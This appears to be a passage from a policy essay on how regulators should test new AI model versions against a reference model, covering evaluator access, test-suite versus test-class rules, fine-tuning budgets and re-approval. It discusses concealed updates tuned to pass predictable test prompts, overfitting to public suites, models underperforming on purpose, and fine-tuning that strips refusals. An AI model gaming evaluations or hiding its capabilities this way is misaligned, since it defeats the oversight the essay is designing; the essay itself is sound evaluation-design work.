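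METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them in public. This arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. NDTV also reports concerns about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

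OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire is to analyse models during training. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work by Transluce at OpenAI's offices to review how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

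OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot is apparently much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees the arrangement falls short of the promise.

This access is harder to place in the ranking of tests. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and other internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. Source code and training data go well beyond what evaluators usually received in 2025. But "model checkpoints" could mean files that assessors can fine-tune or versions they can only query, and Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints under black-box access.

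## Which contexts an approval regime should fix

Outside assessors with a company's source code and checkpoints could run most of the tests in the ranking, but an approval regime still has to decide which ones a new version must pass before release. The four main options all require the new version to be no worse than the reference model, but they differ in the contexts in which testers compare the two.

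### Four candidate rules

The easiest rule to apply is a fixed test suite. The regulator publishes a list of prompts and a scoring rule, and a version passes if it scores at least as well as the reference model. A company can run the suite overnight, a court can repeat it, and everyone knows beforehand what a pass requires. The benchmark condition in the EU Code comes close to this rule, although the company picks the benchmarks. Some developers of open-weight models have done something similar. According to Wallace and colleagues, the makers of Gemma and Llama estimated possible harm from how often the released models refused unsafe prompts.

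An intended-use rule compares the versions in the situations the company offers them for, much as US device law does. METR's draft framework of April 2025 has developers test a model with the tools it will probably have, on realistic inputs, and inside the kinds of systems it will be part of. The best argument for this rule is that testers spend their limited time on situations customers will meet, and a flaw that appears only in a setting nobody will create doesn't delay the release.

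A reachable-contexts rule covers everything that users or plausible attackers can do with the model as released, because attackers don't keep to the intended use. Under METR's revised draft of August 2025, elicitation should match both the expected use and the realistic abilities of people who might misuse the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) would judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. The case for this rule is that harm requires somebody who can cause it, and the rule covers those people without including implausible attackers.

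The strictest option is to require the strongest available class of tests, including fine-tuning, for every release. Regulators then don't have to predict what attackers will try, and the approval still holds if the weights leak. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before publishing it. Even this rule needs a limit on the attacker's resources. Wallace and colleagues excluded attackers who could build a comparable model from scratch. That limit is sensible because such attackers wouldn't need OpenAI's model.

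Developers' written policies leave much of this unspecified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI scored 90% for its account of elicitation, while five developers scored 0% because they showed no sign of matching their elicitation methods to attackers. Seven scored 10% or less on how fine-tuning, scaffolds and other later improvements could make a model more capable. These scores measure written commitments, not the tests companies run, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

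In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compiled a table of what developers had reported about their tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described using scaffolds, tools or repeated attempts to elicit dangerous capabilities. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no such methods, though they may have used some without reporting it. Three of these five developers' models (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6) had open weights, so developers reported least about testing some of the models that users could alter most. A year later, Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before an open-weight release.

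### A suite and a class

A suite is a finite list of tests. A class is defined by a description of which contexts count, including ones that nobody has written down yet. For example, "these 1,000 questions about drug doses" is a suite, and "any question that asks for a drug dose in other units" describes a class. A developer can satisfy a rule based on the suite by getting the model to answer those 1,000 questions correctly, but a rule based on the class also requires the model to handle units that the questions may not use, such as grains.

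Developers can train towards a known suite without meaning to. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate versions that all give harmful replies to 2% of prompts, but to different prompts. It runs each one on a public suite of 1,000 prompts and releases the version with the best result. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will give only about 12 harmful replies instead of 20. The released version seems 40% safer than the average candidate, but on new prompts it is as harmful as the rest. A version can also seem safer than it is if the suite's questions end up in the training data.

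A provider can also deliberately hide a change from testers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a concealed update, in which the provider changes the system behind a model's name and tunes the new system to answer the expected test prompts as the old one did. The provider can predict those prompts from public benchmarks and standard auditing practice. A tester who sends only those prompts won't find the change, even with a million queries.

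To prevent this, a regime can fix the class, the budget and the observation, and leave the individual tests open. A rule about cyberattacks might read:

- **Class:** requests to break into a practice server, in any wording, with a terminal and a browser.
- **Budget:** $10 per attempt, 400 attempts per version, and two weeks for testers to look for better prompts.
- **Observation:** whether the attempt gains access to the server.

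The regulator then draws new tests from this class for each comparison. METR suggests a less arbitrary budget for long tasks, which is to continue a run until the model stops improving or the run has cost as much as a skilled person would charge for the work.

Testers spend the two weeks searching because a random draw measures an average, while the "no worse than" relation has to hold in every context of the class. They should search equally hard for prompts that break the reference model. Otherwise the new version may look worse only because they tried harder to break it.

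Ristea and Mavroudis suggest combining public tests, which anyone can repeat, with secret tests that the tester replaces over time. If a provider has adapted its system to the public tests, the secret test results change while the public ones stay the same. Suppose a concealed update changes 1% of replies in the class but none in the public suite. Rerunning the public suite would never reveal the update, but 300 fresh prompts from the class would have a 95% chance of producing at least one changed reply.

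A private test on a hosted model stays private only until the tester sends it, because the prompt passes through the provider's servers. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend making tests look like ordinary traffic by sending them from varied accounts and locations. For official approval, the regulator could instead run the tests on a copy of the model that the provider can't monitor.

### What fresh tests cost

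Fresh tests make results harder to repeat. The same model may pass in March and fail in June because the new tests are harder. Running the reference model on the same tests removes most of this problem. If both models give harmful replies 2% of the time on the March tests and 5% on the June tests, the difference between them is zero in both months.

The regime also has to count attempts. A version with a 5% chance of passing any one draw has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, so a company that could ask for new tests after each failure might eventually pass by luck. Pooling the results of all the draws prevents this.

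A regulator can make secret tests checkable later by publishing a hash of the test set before the comparison and the set itself afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the regulator didn't choose the tests after seeing how the model behaved. But the tests can't be reused as secret tests once they are published, and new ones can be expensive. If experts charge $200 per task, 400 new tasks cost $80,000.

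The company also loses some legal certainty, because it can't be sure of passing even though it knows the class, the budget and the tolerance in advance. This is a real drawback, which a published suite can still help reduce. Companies can use the suite to find problems early, and regulators can use it to compare results across years. Regulators could refuse approval over a bad enough result on the suite, but they shouldn't grant it on the basis of a good result alone.

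### How the form of release sets the class

Under the reachable-contexts rule, the same weights need different tests depending on how the company releases them:

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the comparison should include |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat in the company's own app | Send any prompt, over long conversations | Adversarial prompts, with the company's filters on |
| Hosted with tools | Supply files and web pages, and have the model act | Runs in scaffolds, with stated limits |
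| Fine-tuning service | Train the model on data the service accepts | Training jobs submitted through the service |
| Open weights | Train or edit the model in any way, without filters | Fine-tuning up to the budget of a capable team |
| Hosted, but stolen | The same as with open weights, for whoever has the copy | Fine-tuning, to decide how well to guard the weights |

Customers with API access can turn a chat model into a model with tools by writing a scaffold and connecting the tools themselves. A fine-tuning service gives outsiders less freedom than open weights do, because the company can inspect the data and refuse a job. METR's revised draft suggests checking customers' identities where their training data could substantially increase a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. Training on harmless texts can also weaken a model's refusals, so inspecting the data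 isn't a complete safeguard.

The budget for open weights can't depend on what an ordinary user could afford. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. They point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If the removal costs $100,000 and 10,000 people download the altered model, the cost is $10 per person.

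Theft is harder to fit into the reachable-contexts rule, because any hosted model's weights could be stolen but may never be. Treating every hosted model as already stolen would turn the rule into the strongest-class rule. The fine-tuning test is better used to decide how much security the weights need. METR's revised draft already ties security to capability by requiring protection against theft by most malicious attackers before a company develops a model above certain capability levels. A regulator who doesn't believe the security will hold should judge the model as if its weights were open.

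Reviewers may also have a reason to fine-tune a hosted model that nobody else can train. METR recommends fine-tuning when a model might be underperforming on purpose. As in Che and colleagues' experiments, a high score after fine-tuning wouldn't prove that prompts could achieve the same.

A company can release a model in stages, and each stage enlarges the class of reachable contexts. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and finally published the weights. Under the reachable-contexts rule, each stage would need its own comparison. The fine-tuning test has to come before the company publishes the weights, because it can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

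### When to reopen an approval

An approval can become outdated even if the weights stay the same. A company might add a browser to its chat model, start a fine-tuning service or publish the weights. Each of these changes lets outsiders use the model in contexts that the original comparison didn't cover.

Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after a material change in training data, later training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities or the form of release. These are mostly changes the developer makes. METR's revised draft also covers changes made by others, such as better elicitation methods, new uses of the model, and serious incidents with similar models. The company has to finish the new assessment before releasing a planned update.

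Lower computing prices can also enlarge the class. In the earlier practice-server example, version 1.1 was no worse than version 1.0 at $1 per attempt but much worse at $10. If prices fell to a tenth, an attacker with $1 could do what used to cost $10. An approval with a dollar budget should therefore lapse when the budget buys much more computing than it did during the test.

Nobody can list every such change in advance, so a regime also needs a fixed schedule for re-evaluation. Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools, while seven of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on setting a regular interval. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The post objects that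 such tests are meant to establish an upper bound. Both points support an expiry date, because even a good upper bound covers only the methods that existed when testers set it.

When the reachable class of contexts grows, the regulator has to reassess the reference model by itself before using it in another comparison, because a comparison can miss an increase in risk that both models share. Suppose access to a browser raises the rate of harmful actions from 2% to 10% for both the reference model and the new version. The difference between them is still zero, so the new version passes even though the rate is five times as high.

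If a model's weights are open, a regulator that reopens its approval can stop further official releases but can't recall the copies people already have. The initial test should therefore allow for attacks that will become affordable later. If the cost of an attack halves every year, one that costs $1 million today will cost $125,000 in three years.

A regulator also needs to know when a hosted system has changed. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026, making 69,600 requests. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even the dated names, which are supposed to refer to fixed versions. Many of these changes may have been harmless, but an outsider can't tell which.

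An approval should therefore list the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and limits it covers, and the company should have to report changes to any of them. Ristea and Mavroudis also propose running models on protected hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the configuration. This would reveal even a concealed update, if the company cooperates and sets up the hardware honestly.

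### Why a strong class doesn't rule out every update

Critics of a strong class of test contexts can object that no two versions would ever pass, since testers can detect even a single training step. A regulator that counted every detectable difference would have to reject every update.

The solution is to record less about each run while keeping the class of test contexts strong. If testers record only whether a harmful task succeeded, a change of wording no longer counts as a difference. A one-sided comparison also lets a safer version pass. Weakening the class would make approval easier too, but the new version could then do anything in the omitted contexts and still be approved. With a coarser observation, testers still look at every kind of context and ignore only the differences that the regime treats as harmless.

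OpenAI's thresholds are an example of a coarse observation based on harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to introduce unprecedented new ones. These levels are probably too coarse for comparing two versions of a model, since a model could become much more dangerous without moving from High to Critical. The success rate on harmful tasks, or the effort needed to succeed at them, would show such a change.

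A coarse observation works only if different testers would record the same result. All 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and many used words like "severe" without giving measurable conditions for them.

Customers also learn less from approval based on harm. A version could give worse medical answers or break a company's software and still pass, so customers would need to run their own comparisons. Harms that nobody thought to record would also go unnoticed. Most developers in Stelling and colleagues' study scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

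Small increases in risk, each within the tolerance, can also add up across a company's products, even if each new version is compared with the same reference model. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has provided for Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Such a report could reveal a rising total that separate comparisons miss.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator has fully assessed version 1.0 of a model for both hosted and open-weight release. For version 1.1, the company has trained the model a little further on technical manuals, some of them about network security, and then trained it to refuse more harmful requests. It calls this a minor update. The regulator runs three tests:

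| Test | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to a suite of 1,000 prompts | 2.0% | 1.8% | At most 1 point higher | Pass |
| Successful break-ins in a scaffold, out of 400 attempts at up to $10 each | 6.0% | 6.5% | At most 5 points higher | Pass |
| Cheapest fine-tuning that raises break-ins to 50% | $40,000 | $3,000 | At least 90% of version 1.0's cost | **Fail** |

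The two passes are unlikely to be luck. At 95% confidence, version 1.1 is at most 0.8 points worse than version 1.0 on the suite and at most 3.3 points worse in the scaffold. In the scaffold, testers used the tools customers have and the best adversarial prompts they could find. For the fine-tuning test, they tried the same datasets and learning rates on both versions, with a spending limit of $50,000. Version 1.1 failed this test because it had learned a lot from the manuals, and its refusals hid this until fine-tuning removed them.

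The verdict depends on the rule and the form of release:

| Rule | Hosted, without a fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Published fixed suite | Approve | Approve |
| Intended use | Approve | Approve |
| Reachable contexts | Approve | Reject |
| Strongest class | Reject | Reject |

The fixed-suite and intended-use rules would let the company publish weights that anyone with $3,000 could turn into a tool for break-ins. The strongest-class rule would prevent this but would also keep the update from customers of the hosted model, who can't fine-tune it. Only the reachable-contexts rule treats the two releases differently, which is the main reason to prefer it.

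Theft doesn't clearly change the verdict on the hosted model. A group that can steal well-guarded weights can probably also afford $40,000, so the lower cost of fine-tuning version 1.1 may matter little to it. The lower cost would matter more if the thief published the weights and people with less money could train them.

METR's April 2025 draft includes a clause that could have drawn attention to the problem before any test. It lets a developer skip some or all of the assessment after a minor modification, but only if the reasons for accepting the original model's risk clearly apply to the modified one. If the regulator accepted version 1.0 partly because the model could provide little information about network attacks, that reason no longer clearly applies after training on the manuals. The clause works only if the company recognises this, and METR replaced it in August with the final Code's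 conditions for similarly safe models.

If the company later wanted to offer fine-tuning of the hosted version 1.1, the regulator would have to reopen the approval. Testers would submit training jobs through the new service, with its data checks in place. If the cheapest job that succeeded despite those checks cost at least $36,000, the regulator could approve version 1.1 for that service too, though still not for release as open weights.
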